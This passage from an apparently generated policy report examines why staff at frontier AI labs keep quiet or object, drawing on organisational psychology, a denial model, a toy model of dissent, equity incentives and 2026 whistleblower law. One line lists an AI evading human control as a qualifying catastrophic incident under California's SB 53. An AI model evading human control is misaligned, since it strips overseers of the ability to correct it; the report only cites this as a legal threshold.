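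The same reasoning can make commercial compromises look like duties. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) argues that if Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good, there is an altruistic case for keeping it ahead, which makes it easier to justify compromising on safety to stay there. In his account, the company at first doubted whether it should do capabilities research at all, but after a period of holding back it came to see pushing the frontier as desirable. He was disturbed by how strong the case had to be for any decision that might make Anthropic fall behind.

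Comparison with rivals helps explain how well-meaning people could take such steps. If staff judge each decision by whether their lab is still more careful than the others, their standard will fall whenever the others become less careful, and their own lab could become less careful every year and still meet it.

One protection is to decide in advance what would count as a reason to stop. Carlsmith did this for his freedom to write but was vaguer about larger questions. He thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race, and he wishes he were more confident that it would. Readers asked him what conditions would justify dropping out. Karnofsky, speaking for himself, has declined to name a level of capability at which Anthropic should halt. He would want to stop if a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, he would ask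 what a pause could achieve, such as whether it would lead to regulation or just make people laugh at Anthropic. That question is sensible, but many of the people answering it would already have accepted the participation argument.

Staff can come to doubt the argument. Zarkesh left Anthropic partly because he was no longer confident that its existence made the world better. But he says his view shifted much further in the three months after he left, during hundreds of conversations with staff at other labs, safety researchers and journalists. According to 杨, he had not realised how far motivated reasoning had shaped his judgement while he was there. Someone who has just resigned also has a motive to find more reasons for leaving.

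Some staff openly accept the danger and stay. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to Jacob Coxon's resignation warning that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Benton, whom Hubinger used to manage, says Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10% and means it. Benton describes safety researchers who feel trapped because less conscientious people will take their place if their companies stop, but they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. These researchers recognize the risk but have concluded that imposing it on others is better than leaving somebody else to do so.

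### Zookeepers and the sense of calling

The most relevant study of what people give up for work they believe in is Bunderson and Thompson's *The call of the wild* (2009), which is about zookeepers. They formed hypotheses from interviews with American zookeepers, then tested those hypotheses in a survey of staff at 157 zoos in the United States and Canada. Knowt's *Study Notes on Neoclassical Calling and Zookeeping* lists 23 interviews and 982 survey responses, and reports that about 82% of zookeepers had degrees although their average pay was under $25,000 a year.

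Many zookeepers saw the job as a calling, work they were born to do and therefore had a duty to do. Those with a stronger sense of calling found more meaning in the work and were more willing to sacrifice pay, personal time and comfort for it. Jeffery Thompson, one of the researchers, said people with a stronger calling earned less (*BYU researcher finds meaningful work often requires sacrifices*, BYU News). He suggested that managers might pay them less because they knew these employees wouldn't quit.

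Other explanations would fit the same pattern. Badly paid zookeepers with no sense of calling may quit, leaving mostly devoted ones in the low-paid jobs. People may also come to describe a job as a calling to justify having accepted low pay. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish between these explanations.

But the conviction that made some zookeepers willing to sacrifice the most, and so easier to underpay, also made them harder to manage. They held their zoo to a higher standard than their colleagues did. Thompson said they could become "a thorn in management's side", because they judged the organisation in moral terms and felt outrage, not just disappointment, when they disagreed with it.

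The finding about pay probably doesn't transfer to frontier labs, where few people are poor. A lab employee with a calling is more likely to give up evenings, outside friendships or the freedom to talk about work. The finding about standards may transfer better, but it comes from zookeepers' self-reported attitudes. Bunderson and Thompson did not count how often anyone refused an instruction or reported a problem. A later survey of 442 zoo and aquarium staff also found that people who considered their job a calling were especially satisfied with it. This supports the positive part of the result, but the survey did not test whether these people accepted more sacrifice or demanded more of their managers.

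### Wrongdoing on an employer's behalf

Other research suggests that loyal staff may go beyond making sacrifices and, to benefit their employer, do things they would normally consider wrong. Organisational psychologists call this unethical pro-organisational behaviour. They measure it with survey questions such as whether people would misrepresent the truth to make their organisation look good.

*Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company* (Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell, 2010) predicted that this behaviour would be more common among people who identified strongly with their employer, seeing its successes and failures as their own. Two field studies supported a narrower claim, that identification went with unethical behaviour when people also believed strongly that they should repay good treatment. Bingham told KSL, in *Professor*, that very conscientious employees could justify such acts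 because they believed in the company and wanted what was best for it.

Umphress and Bingham (2011) proposed an explanation they called neutralisation, in which people overlook the moral side of an act. An engineer might describe a misleading test report as protecting the team and never ask whether it was a lie. Strong values don't necessarily prevent this. BYU News reported that Bingham called Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after concealing its losses, "a classic example of a high-functioning, high-mission, strong-values organization".

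The combined effect of identification and reciprocity appeared in both studies. But both relied on employees' own reports of what they had done or would do, and people may hide misconduct or not recognise it. *Where there is light, there is dark*, a review of the harm that strong identification can do, cites the result as evidence that identification can lead to unethical behaviour. It also describes an earlier proposal that people who identify too closely with an organisation will overwork and suppress their disagreement.

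The zookeepers and the loyal employees behave differently partly because they are committed to different things. A zookeeper's calling is to look after animals, and the zoo is one place to do it, so zookeepers criticise a zoo that neglects its animals. People who identify with an employer are committed to the organisation itself. The participation argument can turn the first kind of commitment into the second. Someone who believes that AGI will go well only if their own lab stays ahead begins to see protecting the lab's reputation as protecting humanity. Generous pay and considerate managers may also make staff feel they owe the lab something. No study appears to have tested whether lab staff act on this combination of belief and obligation.

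### When denial spreads

These studies treat each employee separately. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) uses a mathematical model to examine when one person's refusal to face bad news makes refusing more attractive to the next person. The model does not require anyone to copy their colleagues, fear punishment or have private information.

Each member of a group decides whether to carry on with a shared project (e = 1) or stop (e = 0). Carrying on costs c. The member's eventual payoff from the project is

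θ[αe + (1 − α)ē],

where θ is the project's value, ē is the average choice of the other members, and α is how much of the outcome depends on the member's own choice. Everyone sees the same news about the project. With probability q it is good and θ is θ_H. Otherwise it is bad and θ is θ_L, which may be negative, meaning that carrying on does harm.

Expecting a payoff also makes people feel hope or dread, worth a fraction s of the payoff itself. A member who receives bad news can therefore either accept it and stop, or put it out of mind and carry on, staying hopeful for a while.

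Suppose that carrying on costs 1, the project is worth 10 after good news and −10 after bad news, and the news is good nine times out of ten. A member's own choice accounts for a fifth of the outcome, and s is a quarter. If denial takes no effort in itself and people value the future as much as the present, a member who has received bad news faces these total payoffs:

| | Others accept the news and stop | Others deny it and carry on |
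|---|---|---|
| Member accepts the news and stops | 0 | −10 |
| Member denies it and carries on | −0.5 | −9 |

If the others stop, denial leaves a member worse off, because it adds 2.5 in hope but subtracts 1 for effort and 2 for damage. If the others carry on, they will do 8 in damage whatever this member does, and dreading it subtracts another 2. Denial still subtracts 3, but it now adds 4, half from removing the dread and half from hope. Hope adds slightly less than before because people who habitually ignore bad news can't fully trust their memory of good news.

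The group can therefore settle into either facing the facts or looking away, because nobody gains by being the only one to switch. Everyone is 9 points worse off if the group looks away. A person working alone would bear the whole loss of 10 points, plus 1 more, in return for hope worth 2.5, and would stop.

Bénabou shows that both patterns are possible, for some values of s, when

(1 − q)(θ_H − θ_L) < (1 − α)(−θ_L).

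The right-hand side is the harm that other people's denial does to one member. Here it is 8 and the left-hand side is 2. If carrying on helps the others even after bad news, as optimism often does in a sports team, the right-hand side is negative and denial doesn't spread this way. Bénabou calls this case group morale, and considers it valuable when it gets people to do worthwhile work they would otherwise skip.

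Denial is most contagious in ventures that usually turn out well but have a small chance of disaster, and among people who share a common fate and can't easily leave. AI researchers can change jobs easily, which should protect them from this contagion, but resigning doesn't help them escape a disaster if it is global. Bénabou makes a similar point about global warming, which no individual can escape by acting sensibly. Someone who is sure that others will build dangerous AI anyway is in the right-hand column of the table, where denial is most tempting.

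In the model, subordinates also tend to follow their leaders into realism or denial, because a leader's mistakes hurt them much more than their own mistakes hurt the leader. This may help explain why staff can discuss extinction openly at Anthropic, where senior people do too. The model fits those staff badly if the bad news is that AI is dangerous, but better if it is that their lab's strategy isn't working, which would be more painful for them to admit.

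When the paper appeared, Bénabou knew of no formal study of this kind of denial across a whole firm, but the evidence for its components is better. Two research teams separately told people how they ranked on an IQ test. Participants adjusted their opinions of themselves less after bad news than a rational person would, and came closer to the rational standard after good news. Some paid not to learn their exact score. The bias disappeared when ranks were assigned at random, so it seems to concern news that reflects on the person, as news about a lab's conduct might for someone who has devoted years to the lab.

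Evidence also comes from what people did with their own money. Cheng and colleagues found that managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely than property lawyers, or analysts who covered other industries, to buy a house at the peak of the American housing bubble. This suggests that many of them believed what they were selling. It doesn't show that they got the belief from one another, since optimists may have chosen that line of work.

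### How views form inside labs

Testimony is the nearest thing to direct evidence about AI labs. Leo Gao, the OpenAI employee who commented as leogao on Kovarik's essay, has written that the thinking of safety researchers at labs is "extremely distorted". Gao described incentives to do work that improves products and to avoid thinking too hard about how a method that works now might fail later. Gao also wrote that people come to see helping the company go faster and win as good in itself, a problem Gao considered especially bad at Anthropic, and that they overrate what insiders know and underrate work done elsewhere.

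Gao said that the median lab employee often underpredicts both how fast AI will improve and how alarmingly it will misbehave. If so, working at a lab can make people too calm even though they see the newest models first. Researchers could check this claim, but Gao gave no figures, and a participant in the discussion pointed out that many people outside the labs also underpredict AI progress. Gao thought that LessWrong, where many of the labs' critics write, was closer to sane but distorted in roughly the opposite direction, and recommended spending time in both places.

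Secrecy may make the problem worse. Someone in the same discussion quoted Daniel Ellsberg, the American defence analyst who leaked the Pentagon Papers, who warned that officials given access to secret information soon stop learning from anyone without it, because they keep wondering what that person would say if they knew the secrets. Ellsberg said it takes these officials two or three years to notice how much the secret information leaves out or gets wrong. One person replied that the description matched their own experience, and added that the vast majority of lab employees have been at a lab for less time than that.

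## The cost of dissent

An employee who sees that something is wrong at a lab still has to decide whether to object. Albert Hirschman's account of exit (leaving) and voice (objecting), from a 1970 book on declining firms, organisations and states, helps explain why many people don't. Leaving is usually easy if there is somewhere better to go. Objecting takes time and effort from the person who does it, though everyone benefits if it works. The members who care most about quality may therefore leave first, and the organisation loses the people who would have objected most effectively.

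Hirschman uses "loyalty" to mean an attachment that makes leaving painful even when there is a better alternative. Loyal members delay leaving partly because of this attachment and partly because they hope to fix things from inside. The delay gives them time to object, and the hope gives them a reason to.

Loyalty strengthens voice when members think managers will listen and managers think members might still leave. Managers can safely ignore a member who will never leave, but a threat to resign alarms them more when it comes from someone who clearly wants to stay.

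Hirschman also described loyalty that leads to silence. People who gave up a lot to join an organisation are slow to notice its decline, because noticing would mean admitting that they gave up too much. They may object more strongly once they notice, though. Some organisations do harm that members can't escape by leaving. Hirschman discussed American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in Lyndon Johnson's government. An official who stays to prevent something worse has more reason to stay as things get worse. Colleagues came to treat these officials as the government's resident doubters, which eased the doubters' consciences but made their objections predictable and easy to discount.

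Lab staff who accept the participation argument are in much the same position, since resigning would not protect them from an AI catastrophe.

### A model of the decision to object

The model below is this report's own. Nobody has tested it, and its numbers are only illustrations.

Suppose an employee cares about the mission to degree k. If the employee objects to a decision, there is a chance p that the lab changes course, which makes things safer by an amount Δ. There is also a chance q that the employee loses their place, through dismissal or by being shut out of later decisions. In that case the mission loses V, the value of what the employee would have contributed by staying. Objecting also has a personal cost c, which covers money, legal trouble, friendships and career. The employee objects if

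p·k·Δ > q·k·V + c,

which rearranges to

k(pΔ − qV) > c.

Commitment appears on both sides of the first formula because someone who cares about the mission wants both to improve this decision and to be there for the next one. More commitment makes people more willing to object only if pΔ exceeds qV. Otherwise it makes them less willing, however small the personal cost.

The table sets Δ at 10 and V at 4.

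| Situation | p | q | c | pΔ − qV | Who objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objecting rarely works and is risky | 0.1 | 0.5 | 3 | −1 | Nobody |
| Objecting rarely works and is risky, but has no personal cost | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | Nobody |
| Objecting rarely works, but objectors usually keep their place | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.6 | People with k above 5 |
| Objecting works more often and is fairly safe | 0.3 | 0.2 | 3 | 2.2 | People with k above about 1.4 |
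| Objecting works more often and is fairly safe, but a fortune is at stake | 0.3 | 0.2 | 30 | 2.2 | People with k above about 13.6 |

In the first two rows, no level of commitment is enough to make a person object, even if they are compensated for everything they personally stand to lose. In the last row, compensation matters a great deal, but a sufficiently committed person would object without it.

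The model also reproduces Hirschman's point about delayed exit. Resigning in protest makes q equal to 1, so it can be worthwhile only if p exceeds V/Δ, which is 0.4 here. In the fourth row, an employee with a k of 2 would object internally but would not resign over the issue. Once that employee has decided to leave for another reason, they have no place to lose, and the condition becomes k·p·Δ > c. People who kept quiet for years may therefore speak up on their way out, even if their other views have not changed.

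A lab can easily replace one engineer but not fifty, so objecting as a group might raise p from 0.1 to 0.3 and lower q from 0.5 to 0.2. Everyone with a k above 1.4 would then join, although none of them would object alone. This is the collective action problem that Kovarik described.

V is the hardest quantity to judge because it is the employee's own estimate of their future usefulness, which is easy to exaggerate. Influence saved for a crucial decision is worth something only if the employee eventually uses it, and that decision may look much like the earlier ones when it arrives. But managers may stop listening to a person who objects to everything. Much depends on whether using influence reduces it or increases it. If well-founded objections earn a person credibility, keeping quiet to preserve influence is a mistake even by the employee's own reasoning.

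The model treats objecting only as a means to an end. Hirschman later pointed out that some people find protesting rewarding in itself, which would reduce c and could make it negative.

### Shares

The main argument that shares push lab staff towards profit comes from *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*. Salaried employees normally prefer a cautious company, because they could lose their jobs if a gamble fails, while the owners get most of the gains if it succeeds. Shares give employees part of those gains. AI researchers also have little reason to fear a failed gamble, since other companies would quickly hire them. And unlike most shareholders, they can cripple the company by leaving.

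In February 2024, OpenAI staff sold shares to the investment firm Thrive Capital at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Shares that an employee already held had nearly tripled in value. The chapter uses this theory to explain why OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in November 2023 unless Sam Altman returned as chief executive, but it calls its reconstruction of those events speculative.

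Shares can discourage an objection because it might lower the share price, or because the objector might be dismissed and lose unvested shares. The remedy depends on which risk is greater. Suppose an engineer holds $5 million in shares, including $1.5 million that have not vested and would be forfeited if the engineer left now. If an objection has a 30% chance of delaying a release, and the delay would lower the share price by 2%, the expected loss from the lower price is $30,000. If the objection also carries a 20% chance of dismissal, the expected loss of unvested shares is $300,000.

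For an everyday objection like this, the threat of forfeiture matters far more than the share price. A lab could remove most of that threat by promising that anyone it dismisses after a safety report will keep their unvested shares. If the engineer instead wants the lab to abandon frontier development, which would cut the share price by 80%, the same 30% chance of success makes the expected loss from the lower price $1.2 million, and no vesting rule would reduce that loss.

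The chapter suggests tying share awards to safety. Staff would receive more shares after, say, three years if the company had met its safety goals, and fewer if there had been accidents. Whoever measured safety would have great influence over everybody's pay, so the chapter favours an outside referee. Some dangers might take much longer than three years to appear, but few recruits would accept so long a wait for their shares. The scheme could even discourage dissent, because an employee who reported an accident would reduce their colleagues' pay.

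Another option is for the lab to pay staff in cash raised by selling bonds that it does not have to repay if it meets its social goals. But few investors would buy such bonds.

Giving shares away weakens an employee's personal incentive to stay quiet but may not remove the pressure. Someone who has pledged half their shares to charities that work on AI risk still wants the shares to be valuable, for the sake of the mission. Owning shares can also help an objector, because colleagues may take a costly proposal more seriously from someone who would lose money alongside them.

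### Non-disparagement terms and the "Right to Warn" letter

OpenAI once used even vested equity to discourage criticism. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left the company in 2024, had to either sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement or risk losing nearly $2 million in vested equity. He refused to sign, and the company backed down after press coverage.

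A non-disparagement agreement is broader than a confidentiality agreement because it forbids criticism, even criticism based entirely on public information, and not just the revealing of secrets. In the model, committed staff should be most willing to speak when they leave, because they no longer have a position to protect. OpenAI's terms attached a large personal cost to speaking at that point. Anthropic used similar severance agreements before its leaders disowned them, so the practice was not limited to the less safety-focused lab.

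Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported in June 2024 that OpenAI was removing some of the more onerous language from its agreements after reports in Vox, and had created a hotline for anonymous concerns. Employees were still bound by confidentiality agreements. These were one of the two main complaints in "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published that month. The other was that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report lawbreaking, but many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

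The signatories asked labs to give up non-disparagement terms and tolerate open criticism. They also wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and a promise not to punish people who went public after those channels had failed.

The letter contained few specific allegations. Platformer noted that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the accompanying New York Times article was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. The signatories may have had worse stories that their contracts stopped them from telling, or they may have had none. Gag terms prevent outsiders from knowing which is true, and this harms a lab with nothing to hide as well as its critics.

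### Whistleblower law in late 2026

Lawmakers have since addressed part of the signatories' complaint. The table compares California's SB 53, the proposed federal law, and the European Union's Whistleblowing Directive. It draws on the statutory text published by FindLaw for SB 53, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) for the federal proposal, and a guide by Koivula and Koch for the directive.

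| | California's SB 53 | Proposed federal act | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | In committee in July 2026 | Due to cover breaches of the EU's AI Act from 2 August 2026 |
| Who can use it | Employees who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees, and independent contractors | Almost anyone who learns of a breach through work, including contractors, suppliers and job applicants |
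| What they can report | Catastrophic risks and breaches of the act | AI-related breaches of federal law, and serious dangers that the company has not dealt with properly | Breaches of EU law |
| Whom they can tell | Certain people inside the company, the state attorney general or a federal authority | Certain people inside the company, regulators, law enforcement or Congress | The company or a public authority |
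| Going to the press | No protection | No protection | Protection in limited circumstances |

California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating over these reports or making contracts that prevent them. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court can order temporary relief during the case, and must consider whether the dismissal would deter other staff from reporting. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous internal reporting process. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share reports quarterly with their officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses.

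California's SB 53 gives only narrow protection to lab employees who report dangers. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the law covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A court might read this to include everyone in information security, or only part of a safety team. Labs often use contractors to test models, but LawAI concludes that the law does not protect them, though the Future of Privacy Forum's summary states that it does. According to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

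The danger must also meet a high threshold. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* sets it at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve an AI that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades human control. An engineer who thinks a test was too short can rarely say how many people a failure would hurt. LawAI expects this uncertainty to discourage reports. By comparison, New York's general whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person.

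SB 53 helps dissenting staff more when a company has broken its own published rules. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and it bars them from making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. California's general labour law lets any employee report a breach of these duties to the authorities without showing that anybody is in danger. Staff who joined a lab because of its safety promises can therefore get legal protection for reporting that it has broken some of them.

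What happens after a report is less clear. LawAI says the attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law, and that the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports, has no clear power to make them change their conduct. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, though a dismissed employee can also sue for damages. California is still working out how to apply the law. One choice it faces, according to Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026), is how to triage information about AI incidents. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws, which cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

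In the United States, six senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on 15 May 2025 (U.S. Congress, 2025). Its lead sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, said labs' severance and nondisclosure agreements deterred people who wanted to approach the government (Grassley's office, *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). The bill was still in committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, and does not appear to have passed since. A separate House draft released in June 2026 by Representative Obernolte's office, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, also has a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers.

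Gitau and colleagues support the federal bill but want Congress to strengthen it. The bill would give a successful claimant their job back and twice the pay they had missed, but it doesn't mention equity. Someone with a $400,000 salary who spends six months out of work would receive $400,000 in back pay, but might have lost shares worth several times as much. The bill also doesn't address immigration status, so an employee on a work visa could still have to leave the country.

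Employees of outside testing organisations would not qualify for protection against retaliation by the lab whose model they test. Gitau and colleagues cite the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a corporate fraud law, as a warning. More than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under the Act were dismissed, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary of the public company and not for the company itself. Congress later had to widen the definition of who was covered.

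They also object to the requirement that the company has failed to "appropriately respond" to the danger. A lab could argue that almost any response was appropriate, so the whistleblower would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the response was inappropriate.

Under any of these laws, it is hard to prove why a company dismissed someone. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for unrelated misconduct, which she denies. Gitau and colleagues propose that courts presume retaliation whenever a company punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, unless the company can show otherwise. This would help honest objectors, but it would also give employees who expect to be dismissed for good reason a motive to file a report first.

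**The European Union.** The EU's rules cover the widest range of people, including colleagues and relatives who might suffer for a whistleblower's report, which could matter where couples often both work in AI. Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, applies the directive to breaches of the Act. Enforcement of the Act began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission's AI Office also has a confidential reporting tool. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* says the office will tell people within 14 working days whether it can handle their case, and will normally report on its follow-up within three months.

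Under the directive, staff can also go public if the company or the authorities have not acted properly on an earlier report, usually after three months. They can do so immediately if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. This comes closest to what the "Right to Warn" signatories wanted, although Koivula and Koch note that member states have often made it a last resort.

Most frontier lab staff would have difficulty using the directive because of where they work. It applies only if EU law governs the working relationship, which would normally exclude a researcher on a Californian contract. Google DeepMind's London headquarters and OpenAI's Zurich office are also outside the EU. Koivula and Koch add that it is unclear whether staff could report risks from models that a lab uses only internally, which is how labs first use their most powerful systems.

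### Friends, career and influence

The evidence about the social consequences of dissent is mostly anecdotal. Staff at a frontier lab often work long hours beside people who share their beliefs, so raising a serious objection can strain friendships as well as relations with management. The Anthropic employee who described shares as a tiny influence said colleagues were one of the larger influences.

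These costs may grow with commitment. An engineer who treats the lab as a job probably has friends elsewhere, while someone who moved across the world to work on AGI may have most of their friends at the office. In the model, part of c would then rise with k. If each unit of commitment adds one unit of social cost, the k needed to object in the fourth row of the table rises from about 1.4 to 2.5.

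How much dissent damages a career depends on the kind of work. A good engineer can soon find another job, but few employers can offer a safety researcher access to unreleased frontier models. Those employers may wonder whether a known critic will criticise them next. A law can forbid blacklisting, as the federal bill would, but an applicant rejected for poor "culture fit" will rarely learn the real reason.

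A dissenter can also lose influence without losing their job. Managers may stop inviting them to meetings or move them to less important work, which may count as retaliation if it happens because of a protected report. It is much harder to bring a case against colleagues who become more guarded, or who politely discount the dissenter's concerns because they think they already know the dissenter's views.

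Trust matters especially for staff whose work involves contact with outsiders. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026 for what it called mishandling sensitive information, and that the researchers said they had not acted outside their jobs. Whoever is right, colleagues deciding how frankly to talk to an outside evaluator now have a reason to say less.

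### How much a statute can change

| Cost of dissent | What a statute can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | Compensate people for shares they forfeit after unlawful dismissal | Stop a successful objection from lowering the share price |
| Contracts | Make terms that block reports or criticism unenforceable | Show outsiders whether a silent former employee has anything to report |
| Legal risk | Protect reports to named authorities, and to the public if lawmakers choose | Remove the strain of a long case or doubt about its result |
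| Career | Forbid dismissal, demotion and blacklisting, and protect visa status | Make another lab want to hire a critic |
| Friends | Forbid harassment at work | Preserve friendships |
| Influence on the mission | Return people to their jobs | Make colleagues trust them or leaders take their advice |

In the model, compensation reduces c, and protection against dismissal reduces q. A law that only compensates people helps those who already think objecting would serve the mission, but not the committed staff in the first row of the model's table, who keep quiet because they expect to lose their influence and achieve little.

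Those staff need a better chance that their objections will succeed. If a regulator with the power to delay a release raised p from 0.1 to 0.3, with q still at 0.5 and c at 3, everyone with a k above 3 would object. The power of the office that receives a report may therefore matter more to committed staff than the size of the compensation. Current laws do less to strengthen that power than to address retaliation.

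Someone who believes that humanity's future depends on careful people staying at the lab will see their own dismissal as a public loss as well as a private one. No statute can directly change how large they believe that public loss would be, and no court can compensate them for it. Only evidence that their presence matters less than they think, or that others would carry on the work, would make the loss seem smaller.

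### Telling mission from money

Staff who keep quiet to protect the mission should behave differently in some situations from staff who keep quiet to protect their shares.

One test is to compare how often staff object before and after a vesting date or share sale. If shares keep people quiet, objections should become more common soon after staff have turned some of their shares into cash, since an objection can no longer cost them that money. Staff who stay quiet to protect their influence should object no more often than before. Researchers would need to count internal objections as well as resignations, because people often time a departure to suit their finances even when they have no complaint.

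A sudden rise in a lab's value makes it easier to separate the effect of money on dissent from the effect of belief. An OpenAI employee who received $1 million in shares at the $29 billion valuation would have held about $2.8 million at the $80 billion valuation. A colleague who joined just after the rise with an equal grant would have held $1 million. If the two joined only weeks apart, they probably had similar views about AI, so any consistent difference in how readily such employees objected would suggest that money was the cause. Comparing the earliest employees with recent recruits would not work as well, because the earliest may be both the richest and the most committed.

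What staff object to or keep quiet about can also suggest whether they care more about the mission or their shares. A rule that slowed every lab equally might lower the value of a lab's shares without reducing its lead. Staff who care mainly about the mission could openly support such a rule, while those who care mainly about their shares would have a reason to oppose it. A mission-driven employee might hide an embarrassing incident that threatened the lab's standing with governments, even if they owned no shares.

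People who kept quiet to preserve their influence lose that reason when they leave, but those who still own shares in a private company may have to wait years to sell them. If former staff who have sold their shares criticise a lab much more than those who still hold them, money is a likely explanation for the difference. Some people will still keep quiet after selling because they think the lab is the best hope for a good outcome, and this comparison would not identify them.

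The most direct test would compare people who hold similar amounts of stock and know about the same problem. The more committed among them should object more if money is the main obstacle, and less if the main obstacle is fear of losing influence. A researcher would have to measure commitment before people joined, and would need each lab's records of who objected to what. The internal channels that SB 53 requires will produce such records, but employees can use them anonymously, and researchers could not match anonymous reports to anyone's commitment or shareholdings.

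## Why commitment can also produce dissent

Committed staff may object more than others when a lab breaks a safety promise, because those who joined for that promise lose something they came for. An engineer who took the job for the salary can ignore the broken promise and lose nothing they came for. Psychologists have found some support for the idea that committed staff object more.

### The normative conflict model

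People who identify strongly with a group usually follow its norms more closely than other members. In *On Being Both With Us and Against Us*, Packer (2008) argued that this pattern can reverse. In his normative conflict model, members may depart from a norm to try to change it (dissent) or to distance themselves from the group (disengagement). A member feels normative conflict when the group's conduct falls short of a standard they care about, especially if they think the conduct is harming the group.

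| | Sees no conflict | Thinks the group's conduct is harming it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies strongly | Conforms | Objects, hoping to change the conduct |
| Identifies weakly | Conforms less closely | Stays silent or drifts away |

In Hirschman's terms, strong identifiers use voice, and weak identifiers leave or do nothing.

According to Packer's *The interactive influence of conscientiousness and openness to experience on dissent* (2010), people dissent only if they form a view that differs from the group's and want to express it. Strong identification with the group can make people want to speak. It may also make them more alert to problems, but it can't guarantee that they will see one. Lab staff who all believe that their employer makes the world safer may be very willing to correct its mistakes but still not notice the largest ones.

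Packer tested the model by studying students' views on drinking. Each student entered what looked like an online chat room with three others from the same university and publicly rated their own concern about alcohol on campus. The student then saw the others' ratings and comments, which the researchers had scripted to show little concern about drinking, and replied publicly to one of them.

*Loyal Deviance* (Packer and Chasteen, 2010) reports four studies. In one, people who identified strongly with their groups recalled disagreeing with them and said they had spoken up for the group's sake. In the experiments, students first thought about how a norm might harm either their group or individuals. Strong identifiers dissented more than weak identifiers only after thinking about harm to the group. Packer (2009) found that strong identifiers who were worried about their group said so publicly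 whether or not they expected others to agree. If lab staff behave the same way, some will object without waiting for allies.

When nobody prompts people to think about harm, identification seems to make little difference to whether they dissent. In Packer's chat-room study of 33 students at Ohio State University, about a third disagreed with the scripted comments, and strong identifiers were no more likely to disagree than weak ones. The students most likely to disagree were both conscientious and open to new ideas, and even they disagreed only about half the time. The sample was very small, and Packer designed the study mainly for another purpose. Among 106 students in Toronto, those who identified more with Canada felt more responsible for influencing what other Canadians thought. Each extra point of identification on a six-point scale was associated with about 0.4 more points of felt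 responsibility.

An employee who dissents may risk a career, which is more serious than the awkwardness with strangers that a student risks by criticising campus drinking. *Loyal rebels* (2017) therefore tested the model at work by studying constructive deviance, which means breaking an organisation's rules to help it. Among students with jobs, those who identified with their employer were more likely to do this only if they felt a strong conflict between how it behaved and how it should behave. In a further study of working adults, the link between identification and constructive deviance appeared only among people who found the conflict uncomfortable.

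The model depends on discomfort, which employees at AI labs may not feel. An employee who uses the participation argument to excuse a rushed release may identify with the lab as strongly as before, yet feel no conflict to act on.

Timing may also affect whether committed staff dissent. *The Motivational Dynamics of Dissent Decisions* describes people who identify strongly with a group as torn between keeping it stable now and improving it later. In two experiments, they were more willing to dissent than weak identifiers when thinking abstractly, which tends to favour long-term goals. An engineer with a release due on Friday is probably thinking about details, but might have objected to the release if someone had raised it a month earlier in a discussion of the lab's purpose.

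Dissenters may see themselves as loyal when their colleagues do not. *Redefining Loyalty* (2026) followed 89 Republicans who supported Kamala Harris for US president and 340 who supported Donald Trump. Trump's supporters considered the Harris supporters less loyal, less typical of the party and more likely to defect than the Harris supporters considered themselves. But everyone, including Democrats, felt warmer towards dissenters who seemed more loyal.

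Dissent is harder when it means agreeing with outsiders. In experiments with left-leaning and right-leaning Israelis, *Social Identity and Dissent* found that people who identified strongly with their side were more willing to break with it when that also meant opposing the other side. People punished dissent more heavily if it moved towards the other side, and strong identifiers were especially severe. By analogy, lab staff may tolerate a colleague who says the lab is becoming as careless as its rivals, but be much less patient with one who says the protesters outside are right.

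### Who reports wrongdoing

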